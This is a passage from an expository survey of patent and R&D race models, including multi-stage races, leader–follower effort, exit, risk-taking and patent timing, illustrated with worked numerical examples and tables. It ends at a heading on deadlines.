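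In some models, firms compete without racing for a single prize and do too little research. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz have firms choose how many projects to undertake and how much effort to put into each. They find that the market does less research than is socially desirable, and that the total doesn't depend on the number of firms.

### Choosing the whole distribution of breakthrough times

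Over-investment might result from assuming a constant arrival rate, which lets a firm choose only one number. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) removes that restriction by letting each firm choose any probability distribution over the date of its breakthrough, including some chance of never having one. A firm could, for example, concentrate its chance of success in the second year, or choose a chance that grows steadily with time.

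The firms are identical, their breakthrough dates are independent, and the first to succeed wins a prize of 1, discounted to the start. The cost of a plan depends on its whole distribution of breakthrough dates. Whitmeyer assumes that this cost is smooth and convex, so the marginal cost of moving the distribution further in any direction never falls. He also assumes that, averaged over the dates by which one plan is more likely than another to have succeeded, the marginal cost of raising that probability is at least as high under the first plan. Finally, the marginal cost of an immediate breakthrough must exceed the prize, which stops firms from choosing one.

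Let H(t) be the probability that a given rival has succeeded by date t. With n firms, a breakthrough at t is worth

exp(−rt)(1 − H(t))ⁿ⁻¹

to the firm that makes it, the discounted prize multiplied by the chance that no rival has come first. A planner subtracts the discounted value of the breakthrough that the others would have made later. If a single remaining rival works at a constant rate of 0.70 and the discount rate is 10 percent, that later breakthrough is already worth 0.87. The firm that gets there first gains 1, but it adds only 0.13 to what society would have had anyway.

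Whitmeyer proves that, because of this difference, a firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date in a symmetric equilibrium as under the planner's best plan. The first breakthrough therefore tends to come earlier too. This holds whatever shape of distribution the firms prefer, so the excess speed doesn't depend on memorylessness.

The planner in this comparison must give every firm the same plan and can't close any of them. The planner also values the breakthrough at exactly the winner's prize, so the theorem doesn't cover the case in which society gains more than the winner does. A firm's cost depends only on its own plan, not on when a rival wins. In this respect the result extends Loury's lump-sum race rather than Lee and Wilde's, where a firm stops paying once it has lost.

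## Races that need several breakthroughs

Two firms racing for a single breakthrough are level until one of them wins. If the project has stages, one firm can get ahead, and both must decide whether to work harder or ease off in response. Grossman and Shapiro study the shortest such race, in which each firm must complete two equally difficult stages in order. Grossman and Shapiro interpret these stages as research and development. A firm's first breakthrough earns nothing on its own, each firm sees immediately when the other makes one, and the first to complete both stages wins W.

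When a firm has i breakthroughs and its rival has j, the firm works at speed pᵢⱼ and its position is worth Vᵢⱼ. If one firm has one breakthrough and the other has none, the leader works at speed p₁₀ and the follower at p₀₁.

### Solving the race backwards

Once each firm has one breakthrough, the next one wins the prize. The firms are then in Lee and Wilde's race, where the best speed satisfies

c′(p₁₁) = W − V₁₁

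With V₁₁ known, the next step back is the position in which one firm is ahead. The leader's equations are

rV₁₀ = −c(p₁₀) + p₁₀(W − V₁₀) + p₀₁(V₁₁ − V₁₀)

c′(p₁₀) = W − V₁₀

The last term of the value equation is new. If the follower succeeds, the leader does not lose everything, but its value falls from V₁₀ to V₁₁. The follower, for its part, would gain a place in a level race, and it loses everything if the leader succeeds:

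rV₀₁ = −c(p₀₁) + p₀₁(V₁₁ − V₀₁) − p₁₀V₀₁

c′(p₀₁) = V₁₁ − V₀₁

These four equations determine both speeds and both values. At the start, a breakthrough makes a firm the leader, and a rival's breakthrough makes it the follower:

rV₀₀ = −c(p₀₀) + p₀₀(V₁₀ − V₀₀) + p₀₀(V₀₁ − V₀₀)

c′(p₀₀) = V₁₀ − V₀₀

Take the running example again, with c(p) = p²/2, W = 1 and r = 0.1. Marginal cost is p, so a firm's speed equals its gain from the next breakthrough. The level race at the end has the solution already found, p₁₁ = 0.696 and V₁₁ = 0.304. Substituting V₁₀ = 1 − p₁₀ and V₀₁ = 0.304 − p₀₁ leaves two equations for the leader and the follower:

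0.1(1 − p₁₀) = p₁₀²/2 − p₀₁(0.696 − p₁₀)

(0.1 + p₁₀)(0.304 − p₀₁) = p₀₁²/2

Their solution is p₁₀ = 0.469 and p₀₁ = 0.249, so V₁₀ is 0.531 and V₀₁ is 0.055. The starting speed then solves 1.5p₀₀² − 0.377p₀₀ − 0.053 = 0, so p₀₀ = 0.352.

| Position | Speed | Value | Average wait for the next breakthrough by either firm (years) | Value lost by pausing for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start | 0.35 | 0.180 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
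| Leader | 0.47 | 0.531 | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| Follower | 0.25 | 0.055 | 1.4 | 4.6% |
| Both need one more | 0.70 | 0.304 | 0.7 | 6.4% |

The leader makes the next breakthrough with probability 0.469/(0.469 + 0.249), or about 0.65. Otherwise the firms are level and each has an even chance of winning. The leader therefore wins with probability 0.65 + 0.35/2, or about 0.83.

No firm in this race ever wants to pause. A firm would lose the largest share of its position's value by pausing when the two are level near the end. A leader would lose the smallest share from a month's pause, because even if the follower catches up, the leader keeps a position worth 0.304. The follower stays in because working slowly costs it almost nothing, but it may prefer to quit if there is a fixed running cost.

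### Why leaders work harder and level races are fiercest

As long as the follower stays in the race, Grossman and Shapiro prove for any convex cost function that

p₁₁ > p₁₀ > p₀₁ and p₁₁ > p₀₀

The first ranking to prove is p₁₁ > p₁₀. When a firm needs one more breakthrough, its next reward is W whether or not its rival has caught up, so its speed depends only on the value of its current position. The ranking therefore holds exactly when V₁₀ exceeds V₁₁, meaning that a leader loses by being caught. If a leader did not lose by being caught, it would have no reason to speed up because of the follower, and would work no faster than a firm with no rival. But a firm in the level race works faster than a firm with no rival, so p₁₁ would exceed p₁₀. By the speed conditions, V₁₀ would then exceed V₁₁, which contradicts the assumption.

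The leader outpaces the follower because it has more at stake in the next breakthrough. The leader will have W if it succeeds and V₁₁ if the follower does, so its stake is W − V₁₁. The follower will have V₁₁ if it succeeds and nothing if the leader does, so its stake is V₁₁. Two equal rivals can't expect more than the prize between them, so 2V₁₁ is less than W, which makes the leader's stake larger. In the example, the stakes are 0.70 for the leader and 0.30 for the follower.

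The proof has to allow for costs and discounting as well. The leader is faster if W − V₁₀ exceeds V₁₁ − V₀₁. Substituting the values and multiplying by r + p₁₀ + p₀₁ turns this condition into

r(W − V₁₁) + p₀₁(W − 2V₁₁) + (p₀₁ − p₁₀)V₁₁ + c(p₁₀) − c(p₀₁) > 0

The first two terms are positive. Suppose the follower were at least as fast as the leader. With convex costs, its extra spending c(p₀₁) − c(p₁₀) would be at most (p₀₁ − p₁₀)c′(p₀₁). Since c′(p₀₁) = V₁₁ − V₀₁, the remaining terms would sum to at least (p₀₁ − p₁₀)V₀₁, which is not negative. The condition would then hold, so the leader would be faster, which contradicts the supposition.

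This ranking also implies one for the two level positions. Rearranging W − V₁₀ > V₁₁ − V₀₁ gives W − V₁₁ > V₁₀ − V₀₁. Because falling behind lowers a firm's value, V₀₀ > V₀₁, and so V₁₀ − V₀₁ > V₁₀ − V₀₀. Therefore W − V₁₁ > V₁₀ − V₀₀, which means that a firm gains more from the next breakthrough when both firms need one than when both need two.

When a follower draws level, both firms speed up, from 0.47 and 0.25 to 0.70 in the example. The former leader has just lost 0.23 of value and has that much more to gain by winning. The former follower would now win the whole prize with its next breakthrough. Each firm also speeds up in response to the other's higher speed.

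### When one firm pulls ahead

The first breakthrough of the race has less predictable effects. Grossman and Shapiro identify two opposing influences on the effort of the firm that makes it. Being nearer the prize raises effort, even in a firm with no rival, as long as the discount rate is positive. They call this the pure progress effect. But the firm's rival may slow down or leave, and the diminished rivalry effect is the leader's weaker incentive to hurry when it faces less competition.

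The example lets us roughly separate the effect of progress from that of weaker rivalry, and the effect of progress is clearly larger. If the follower kept working at its starting speed of 0.35, the leader's best speed would rise from 0.35 to 0.49. Because the follower actually slows to 0.25, the leader's best speed rises only to 0.47.

Part of that rise comes from the leader having a more valuable position to defend, not from being nearer the prize. Vickers solved the same race without discounting, where a firm with no rival would have no reason to speed up between stages. The leader still speeds up slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. A firm at the start loses 0.18 if its rival succeeds, while a leader loses 0.29 if it is caught.

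The follower's reward for the next breakthrough falls from V₁₀ to V₁₁, or from 0.53 to 0.30 in the example. If the leader's speed stayed at 0.35, the follower would slow to 0.24. But the leader speeds up, which raises the follower's speed slightly, to 0.25.

Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with costs of the form f + pᵉ, for values of e from 1.5 to 8 and a wide range of prizes, fixed costs and discount rates. When the follower stayed in, the leader usually worked harder than at the start. The exceptions came at low values of e, where increasing speed costs little and competition at the start is already intense. No follower sped up after falling behind in any of the simulations. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, proves that a follower never does so when costs are quadratic and there is no fixed cost.

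It can happen under other cost functions. Suppose each firm can work at speed 1 for nothing or at speed 2 for 4 a year, the prize is 15 and there is no discounting. The extra speed is worth paying for only if the next breakthrough brings a gain of more than 4. If both firms start slowly, the gain at the start is 3.75, so neither wants to speed up. After the first breakthrough, the gain is 5.25 for the leader and 4.25 for the follower, and both switch to the higher speed. The follower would prefer the slow speed if the leader also stayed slow. Grossman and Shapiro give the general form of this example and describe the slow start as part of the only equilibrium. With these numbers, however, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms work fast from the beginning, and each firm's expected payoff is then 5 instead of 6.

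The simulations, which cover a much wider range of cases than two-speed firms, support what Grossman and Shapiro call the typical pattern, in which the leader speeds up and the follower slows down.

### A patent for the first stage

The firms do much of their spending in the last stretch, when they are level. A patent office could prevent this spending by granting the patent for the intermediate result, which would force the follower to stop. In the running example, the leader would then slow from 0.47 to 0.36, the speed of a firm with no rival, and its position would be worth 0.64, more than the combined 0.59 for leader and follower when the race continues.

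However, the firms would compete harder for such a patent. Their starting speed rises from 0.35 to 0.46, which offsets most of the benefit, so each firm's value at the start rises only from 0.180 to 0.187. The finished discovery arrives after 3.9 years on average instead of 3.1. Grossman and Shapiro found cases in which an early patent raises the firms' joint profits from the first breakthrough onward but lowers them over the whole race. With high discount rates or steeply rising costs, an early patent can lower joint profits even from the first breakthrough onward, because closing a laboratory then wastes too much capacity.

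In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002) let the patent office choose both the prize and what a firm must accomplish to win it. They note that most patent races end before the research and development is complete.

A joint laboratory for the first stage has the opposite effect. It spares the firms an expensive first contest and some duplicated work, but it guarantees that they reach the stage where they compete hardest. In the example, the firms' combined value at the start is 0.41 if they run both laboratories at the speed that is best for the pair, against 0.36 without the venture. Grossman and Shapiro found that joint ventures reduce profits in some cases where fixed costs are large or the prize is small, and where the follower would otherwise have dropped out.

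### What a firm's history still determines

Within each stage the race is still memoryless, so time spent on an unfinished stage has no lasting effect. A firm changes speed only when it or its rival makes a breakthrough, because a breakthrough by either changes the value of the firm's next one.

The number of stages each firm has completed continues to affect how hard the firms work, but the order in which they completed them does not. Two firms with one breakthrough each work equally hard, even if one made its breakthrough five years earlier.

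An outsider who can't see the stages would not find the project memoryless. Suppose a single firm works through two stages at a constant rate λ. If it has not finished by time t, the probability that it has already completed the first stage is λt/(1 + λt), so the probability per unit of time that it finishes the project is

λ × λt/(1 + λt)

With λ = 0.5 a year, this rate is zero at the start, 0.25 after two years and 0.42 after ten. The outsider can use elapsed time as evidence about the hidden stage. Firms that can see each other's breakthroughs don't need this evidence.

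### A race in which one firm's advance sets the other back

The two-stage race has only four positions. To study how effort changes as a gap widens, Harris and Vickers used a race on a line. Each breakthrough moves the position one step towards the firm that made it, and a firm wins when it is N steps ahead. As in a tug-of-war, one firm's advance is its rival's setback. Past breakthroughs matter only through their effect on the current gap.

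Vickers solves an early version exactly, with costs of p²/2 and no discounting. Let Vₙ be the value of being n steps ahead, where a negative n means being behind, and let pₙ be the speed of a firm in that position. The gain from a breakthrough is Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ, so this is also the firm's speed. The value equation becomes

0 = pₙ²/2 − p₋ₙ(Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)

Here p₋ₙ is the rival's speed, since the rival is n steps behind. The loss Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁ equals pₙ₋₁, which gives

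pₙ² = 2p₋ₙpₙ₋₁

Putting 1 − n in place of n leaves the right side unchanged. It follows that pₙ = p₁₋ₙ, and so p₋ₙ is the same as pₙ₊₁. The equation then becomes

pₙ₊₁/pₙ = ½ × pₙ/pₙ₋₁

Each further step of lead therefore halves the ratio of one speed to the previous one. Since p₁ equals p₀, the speeds are

pₙ = p₀ / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

When two firms are level, their speed depends on N, the number of steps a firm must lead by to win. Their speed is 0.67 times the prize if N is 1, 0.38 times the prize if N is 2, and close to 0.305 times the prize if N is 4 or more. The table uses a prize of 1 and a large N.

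| Gap in steps | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader makes the next breakthrough | Leader wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.152 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 89% | 99% |

A firm that takes the lead does not slow down at first, but its rival halves its speed. Once the gap is two steps, the race is nearly decided, even if the finish is a hundred steps away. The follower works little because it would have to win a level race again before it gained anything from its efforts. The leader can then slow down too, although it remains 2ⁿ times as fast as the follower.

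Vickers also considers dividing the same winning distance into more, smaller steps. A lead of a given distance then reduces both firms' efforts more, and the race becomes a near-monopoly sooner.

Harris and Vickers (1987) show that in this one-dimensional race the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. According to *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond 2022), an equilibrium in which speeds depend only on position exists for a fairly general class of cost functions, and a symmetric one exists if the firms have the same costs and prizes. Harris and Vickers prove that the symmetric equilibrium is unique if cost is speed raised to a power greater than 1, or under weaker assumptions if the race is short.

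Such a race may also have asymmetric equilibria. Hammond reports that computer simulations by Harris and Vickers appeared to show 2N − 1 equilibria for certain cost functions in a race with N positions between the two ends. In Hammond's own related game, played on an endless line, every equilibrium has a "battlefield" where both players spend heavily, and it can be at any point on the line. Which player is ahead therefore depends partly on where both expect the battlefield to be.

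The near-total collapse of effort also depends on firms not discounting future payoffs. A leader far ahead is almost in the position of a firm with no rival, which hurries only if delay lowers its payoff.

### Early luck and unequal firms

In the example, two level firms in a tug-of-war together spend an expected third of the prize's value if a one-step lead wins the race, and 52 percent if it takes a two-step lead. The share levels off at about 61 percent as the required lead grows, so even in a very long tug-of-war the firms don't spend the whole value of the prize.

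Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* for a broad family of contests made up of separate battles. Each battle is a single round in which greater effort improves the odds of winning, with no random waiting time, but the same discouragement appears. They attribute it to exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order. An early win therefore counts for the rest of the contest, and a lead can grow until the follower has little reason to try.

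For comparison, consider a contest in which the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's advantage, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as K increases. By this account, races that need several breakthroughs become one-sided because completed stages are permanent. A field in which new discoveries regularly made old ones worthless might stay competitive for much longer.

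The firms in these models are usually identical, but small differences between them can matter a great deal over many rounds. In Hammond's game, the players stake money on each move, and each player's chance of winning the move is its share of the total stakes. The equilibria he studies, in which stakes depend only on position, exist only if the two players' prizes are almost equal. He estimates numerically that the prizes can differ by at most about one part in ten thousand. On a long but finite line, changing the relative prizes by about that much is enough to shift dominance from one player to the other.

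Hammond (2025), in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, then studies a continuous version with random disturbances and finds that no difference is possible there. These results concern particular games, and the extreme sensitivity may not carry over to research races. The discouragement effect seems more robust. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, finds it in another continuous model that allows unequal players and a more general class of costs than the original.

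### A race in which each firm counts its own steps

A rival's breakthrough rarely undoes a firm's own, so few research contests work like a tug-of-war. In Harris and Vickers's second model, the first firm to complete a given number of stages wins. They call this race two-dimensional because its state consists of two numbers, the number of stages each firm has left. Grossman and Shapiro's race is the two-stage case with discounting.

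This race is harder to solve for general costs, but backward induction works because firms can't lose completed stages, so the race always moves towards an end. Hammond notes that the equilibrium is unique under reasonable assumptions about costs. Vickers computes the speeds for three stages, again with costs of p²/2, a prize of 1 and no discounting. The table gives the firm's own speed.

| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
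|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Both results from the tug-of-war hold throughout this table. The leader is always faster than its follower, and a firm with a given number of stages left works hardest when its rival has the same number left. Level firms also speed up as they approach the finish, from 0.30 to 0.36 to 0.67. A one-stage lead at the beginning gives a firm a little over a 75 percent chance of winning, and a two-stage lead gives it about a 94 percent chance.

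A firm can slow down as it gets closer to the prize. When a firm has two stages left and its rival has three, the firm works at 0.31. If it then completes another stage, it slows to 0.17 because the rival is now so far behind. Vickers writes that the players' proximity to each other spurs greater effort than "proximity to the finishing line".

This easing off also depends on how patient the firm is. With a discount rate of 10 percent and the other assumptions unchanged, the same firm works at 0.32 with two stages left and speeds up to 0.37 after the next breakthrough. A leader therefore does not always slow as its lead grows when delay reduces the value of winning. In this example, it does slow when its rival falls further behind. With one stage left, it works at 0.70 against a level rival, 0.47 against a rival one stage behind and 0.37 against a rival two stages behind.

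Harris and Vickers claim less for the general two-dimensional race than for the tug-of-war, saying that the same results hold "under certain conditions". Vickers is also cautious, though he sees no reason to think his findings hold only for a narrow class of cost functions. In the paper's numerical work on races of up to ten stages, Hammond reports, the effort of two level firms can rise and fall as the number of remaining stages changes when costs are a power of speed. Surprisingly, level firms may therefore work harder at some stages than at others nearer the prize. In a laboratory patent race, Kassab and Xie (2025) observed the highest effort from tied players and the lowest from followers, but other experiments have given the theory less support.

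### Solving races with many stages

Exact solutions quickly become impractical as stages and choices multiply, so Judd (2003), in *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, uses an approximation. He starts with a prize of zero, where the solution is trivial because nobody does any research. He then calculates how effort changes as the prize grows slightly, as a Taylor series approximates a curve near a known point. This perturbation method lets him analyse a race with many stages in which each player can choose among several projects.

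Judd finds that strategic reactions are ambiguous in general, and that a player may spend more as its opponent moves ahead. Grossman and Shapiro could produce this response only with their two-speed example. Judd's result shows that the response doesn't require such restricted choices, but gives little indication of how common it is.

The method's main weakness is that it applies only to small prizes, an objection Grossman and Shapiro made to the 1985 version of Judd's paper. In the running example, with a prize of 1, a rival nearly doubles a firm's speed in the last stage, from 0.36 to 0.70. With a prize of 0.01 and the same costs and discount rate, a rival raises it by only 0.4 percent, because both firms work so slowly that neither is much of a threat to the other. The approximation is therefore most accurate when rivalry has the least effect, and it doesn't cover the fierce races between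 level firms in the other models.

Judd also lets players choose how much risk to take, and finds that they invest relatively too much in risky projects. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) examines how a firm's position in a two-stage race affects the risks it takes. The leader again invests more than the follower, and competition is more vigorous in the later stage. But the follower is more likely to choose a risky route over a safer one that requires the same effort on average. A firm that is behind gains little from finishing at the expected time if the leader will probably have won by then, so it may prefer a route with a better chance of finishing unusually early.

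## When the trailing player gives up

Every follower in the staged races described above keeps working, because slow work costs little and may still bring a lucky breakthrough. If effort produced progress with certainty, a follower could not get lucky and might have no reason to work at all.

### Races without luck

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, analyse a race in which two players take turns choosing how much to spend. The spending moves a player a known distance towards the finishing line. The first to arrive wins the prize, and neither player gets its money back.

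Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a simplified numerical version. On each turn a player can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each player. A player with no rival would take single steps, since two of them cost less than one double step.

The solution works backward from the finish. If both players are within two steps of it, whoever moves first goes straight there, because the prize is worth more than the move's maximum cost of 4. If one player is within two steps and the other is three or more steps away, the distant player can't finish on its next turn, and if it comes closer, its rival will finish immediately. Anything the distant player spends is wasted, so it gives up, and the nearer player completes the race one step at a time.

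If both players have three or four steps left, the first to move can get within two steps of the finish, and its rival then gives up. By the same reasoning, a player with three or four steps left beats one with five or more, whoever moves first. A one-step lead therefore decides the race when the players have two and three steps left, or four and five, but when they have three and four left, the first to move wins.

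In these equilibria only one player moves, because its threat to speed up keeps the other out. When both are three steps from the finish, for example, the first mover plans to spend 3 in total. If its rival unexpectedly took a step, the first mover would reply with a double step, which would raise its total spending to 5. Osborne points out that a player who could never borrow more than 3 could not make this threat. A limit on borrowing can therefore change the outcome even if the winner would never have needed the extra money.

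Vickers distinguishes a player's "safety zone", where that player wins whoever moves first, from a "trigger zone", where the first mover wins but may have to hurry on its first turn to reach its safety zone. As the time between turns gets shorter, the trigger zones shrink to a line, provided a player can't cover much ground by spending heavily in a single very short turn. Almost every starting position is then in one player's safety zone. If the players are otherwise identical, the one nearer the finish wins, however small its lead, and the other quits at once.

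A player who starts farther from the finish than its rival can still win if it values the prize more, has a lower discount rate or runs a more efficient laboratory. For example, if speed is the square root of spending and both players discount the future equally, a player who values the prize twice as much as its rival wins even if it starts up to 41 percent farther from the finish. Harris and Vickers suggest that an established monopolist may therefore have little to fear from potential competitors in a patent race.

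### A small head start when discovery is random

The follower may give up even when success depends partly on luck. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, discovery arrives randomly, at a rate that rises with the total time a firm has worked. A firm would profit alone, but both would lose money if they kept working until one succeeded.

Suppose a laboratory needs a year to set up and then makes the discovery at a rate of 1 a year. Work costs 4 million dollars a year throughout, the prize is 10 million, and there is no discounting. A laboratory working alone can expect to gain 2 million. Two that start together can each expect to lose 1 million, because each pays for the set-up year but wins only half the time.

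If one laboratory starts a month early, then after about ten weeks it has paid enough of its set-up costs to expect a profit from continuing, even if its rival never quits. From then on, it will stay in the race whatever the rival threatens to do. The rival has by then worked for less than six weeks and would lose another 0.8 million on average by continuing, so it quits. Both laboratories can foresee this, so the rival never starts. The same argument applies to a head start of one day.

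The rival would have had a good chance of winning if it had stayed. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that a follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning, to stay in such a race.

They assume that a firm that stops can't return, and that no firm can commit to research in advance. If a follower could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader would do better to leave.

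### How a follower can get ahead

Competition returns if the follower can overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. A two-stage project can allow this. If the arrival rate is constant within each stage, both firms may work on the first stage even though the market has room for only one. When one completes that stage, the other quits.

They also consider a first stage in which experience raises the arrival rate. Depending on the costs and the prize, a less experienced firm may quit at the start, work until a certain date, or stay. The date matters because the rival gives up if the less experienced firm completes the first stage early, but later the rival has built up so much experience that it continues, which makes the lead less valuable.

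The follower can also overtake by moving before the leader can react. In their third model, progress is certain, but the firms move simultaneously and see each other's steps only afterwards. In an example with Osborne's step costs and a prize of 10, the leader needs one step and the follower needs two. If both finish on the same turn, the firm that has gone farther wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

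If the leader takes a single step, the follower can draw level with a double step. If the leader expects this, it will take a double step itself, and the follower would then rather quit. Both firms therefore randomize in equilibrium. The leader takes the single step 80 percent of the time, and the follower takes the double step 60 percent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins 24 percent of these races, but its winnings only just cover its costs. The leader's expected payoff is 6, compared with 9 if it had no rival.

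A follower who is two or more steps behind is certain to quit. When the firms can observe each other more often, a smaller lead drives the follower out, and with continuous observation any lead does. Fudenberg and colleagues doubt that followers generally expect to earn nothing, because they would expect to earn something if discovery were random enough and delays were long enough. Osborne suggests that uncertainty about a rival's costs could also keep both players active, at least until one has seen how the other behaves.

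### The exit condition in a memoryless race

In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, the arrival rate is constant at any given speed, and a follower can catch up with one breakthrough. If the leader works at speed q and the follower at speed p, the follower's position is worth

V₀₁ = (pV₁₁ − c(p)) / (r + p + q)

The follower can make this positive only if V₁₁ exceeds the minimal average cost a, so it quits if and only if V₁₁ is below a. As in the race for a single breakthrough, a rival's greater speed alone can't make the follower quit.

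Since V₁₁ is always less than half of W, a firm may reasonably enter a race and leave as soon as it falls behind. Each stage is memoryless, so a follower that doesn't quit when the leader makes its breakthrough won't quit later while it remains in that position.

Add a fixed running cost f to the earlier example, so that c(p) = f + p²/2, with W = 1 and r = 0.1. The average cost f/p + p/2 is lowest at speed √(2f), where it also equals √(2f). In the level race near the end, the speed solves

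1.5p₁₁² − 0.9p₁₁ − (0.1 + f) = 0

and V₁₁ is 1 − p₁₁.

| Fixed cost f | V₁₁ | a | Follower | Follower's value | Leader's value | Value to each firm at the start | Average time to finish (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.304 | 0 | Stays | 0.055 | 0.531 | 0.180 | 3.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.280 | 0.245 | Stays | 0.010 | 0.484 | 0.099 | 2.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.272 | 0.283 | Quits | 0 | 0.561 | 0.111 | 3.4 |

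The follower stays in the race when the fixed cost is below about 0.0375 and leaves when it is higher. As the cost rises to that level, the follower's value falls gradually to zero, but the leader's value jumps when the follower leaves. Both firms are better off at the start with a fixed cost of 0.04 than with 0.03, because the race is less likely to turn into an expensive contest between level firms. But the discovery takes about seven months longer at the higher cost.

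In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, followers were most likely to quit when fixed costs were large, the prize was small, costs rose steeply with speed, or firms discounted the future heavily. In the example, with a fixed cost of 0.04, a prize only 4 percent larger would keep the follower in the race. With a fixed cost of 0.03, the follower would quit if the discount rate were 30 percent instead of 10 percent.

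A leader could also let the follower catch up by licensing its first-stage result. At a fixed cost of 0.03, this would raise the firms' combined value from 0.49 to 0.56, so they could agree on a fee that benefits both. At a fixed cost of 0.04, it would reduce their combined value from 0.56 to 0.54, so the leader does better to let the follower quit. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing a firm that would otherwise quit tends to be profitable when discounting is heavy or costs rise steeply, conditions that make a second laboratory especially useful.

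### Gambling to catch up

Willingness to take risks can also keep a follower in a race it would otherwise leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) shows this in a model with a safe and a risky research method.

Two players pay the same flow cost c while they work, and each can see the other's progress. A safe method moves a player forward at a steady rate of 1. A risky method moves it forward at an average rate of 1 + π, with random fluctuations of variance σ² per unit of time. The player ahead wins the prize P at a constant arrival rate λ, and the player behind can't win until it catches up. A player who quits can't return.

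The players' decisions depend only on the gap between them. If both used the safe method, the follower could never close the gap and would keep paying with no chance of winning. A follower who stays in the race must therefore use the risky method, even if it is slower on average. Once the gap reaches a critical size k\*, the follower quits.

The leader's choice depends on how good the gamble is:

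| Average return on the risky method | Follower, if the gap is below k\* | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the safe method | Gambles | Plays safe |
| Somewhat better | Gambles | Plays safe with a small lead, gambles with a large one |
| Much better | Gambles | Gambles |

Suppose the prize is $10 million, the leader's arrival rate is 0.5 a year, work costs $2 million a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. Let σ be 1, so that the typical random gain or loss from a year of using the risky method equals a year of safe progress. If the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, the follower stays in the race until it is about 11 months of safe work behind. If the risky method is only half as fast on average, the follower still stays until it is about 10 months behind, because the occasional large gain is worth more to it than steady progress.

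A leader has more to lose from bad luck, and in this example it uses the risky method at every gap only if that method is at least 30 percent faster on average. If the method is 15 percent faster, the leader avoids it until the follower is within about six months of quitting. The leader then switches to it, because a lucky gain would drive the follower out and guarantee the leader the prize, while an unlucky loss would probably still leave it ahead.

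The critical gap shrinks as the gamble becomes less variable. With equal average speeds, k\* is proportional to σ, so if σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the follower quits when it is only about five weeks behind. As the variance approaches zero, so does the critical gap. A follower in this model stays only because it can gamble, so without variance it quits at the slightest disadvantage, as in Harris and Vickers's race.

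That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a follower can't win from behind. Liu relaxes it by giving the follower a lower arrival rate than the leader, and finds the same types of equilibrium as long as the follower's prospects don't justify staying for good. He also lets an organiser divide a fixed budget between winner and loser. Giving everything to the winner keeps the follower in the race longest when the budget is small, but two almost equal prizes can keep both players working until one succeeds when it is larger. Liu proves uniqueness only among equilibria that satisfy the usual value equations, and leaves open whether others exist.

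### Ending the race before the project is finished

A patent office can also force a follower to stop when it would prefer to continue. Judd and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which can patent a drug before proving that it is safe and effective. In their model, the first of two firms to reach stage D of an N-stage project gets the exclusive right to complete it. The other firm must stop, and the winner collects its prize when it finishes the project.

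As in the two-stage race, an early patent avoids duplicated work but makes research more intense at the start and slower at the end. The best policy depends largely on how much economic loss comes from rewarding the winner. Patent monopolies raise prices and prevent some worthwhile sales, and the taxes that fund cash prizes also distort the economy. The table gives the policies that maximise total benefits minus all costs in the five-stage example. A patent at stage 0 means that the patent office picks a firm at random before any research begins.

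| Economic loss per dollar of prize | Equal firms: patent stage | Equal firms: prize as share of social benefit | One firm with twice the costs: patent stage | One firm with twice the costs: prize as share of social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 34% | 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10% | 4 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 5 | 10% | 3 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 5 | 8% | 3 | 10% |

If rewards cause no losses, a single firm that receives the whole social benefit has the right incentive, and a race would only duplicate work. If rewards do cause losses, the office does better to offer a small prize and rely on rivalry to speed up the firms. Equal firms then keep racing until one finishes.

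When firms differ in efficiency, a race also helps to select the more efficient one, because a high-cost firm is less likely to win a long race by luck. But in a long race the efficient firm may get so far ahead that its rival almost stops working, and the leader can then reduce its own effort. When large prizes are too costly, the patent office therefore awards the patent earlier, which keeps the weaker firm competitive until the award. If cost is proportional to effort, a firm that falls far enough behind quits without any intervention.

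In the version published in 2012, Judd and colleagues conclude that races are undesirable only if rewards cause little loss, the firms are similar, and the planner counts the firms' profits as well as consumer benefits. A planner who cares only about consumers ignores the cost of duplicated research and always wants a race. In the five-stage example with equal firms, that planner awards the patent only on completion and offers a prize worth a tenth of the social benefit, even when rewards cause no loss.

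## Deadlines, late starts and early stops

The value of still being in the race, V, falls as a deadline T approaches, even though the arrival rate does not change. For the laboratory that can only work or rest and has no rival (W = 10, c = 3, λ = 1), V is 6.65 three years before the deadline, 4.42 one year before and 0.67 with a tenth of a year left. Winning gains the laboratory W − V, which grows as the deadline approaches, so the laboratory's position has to include the date.

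### Racing to a final date

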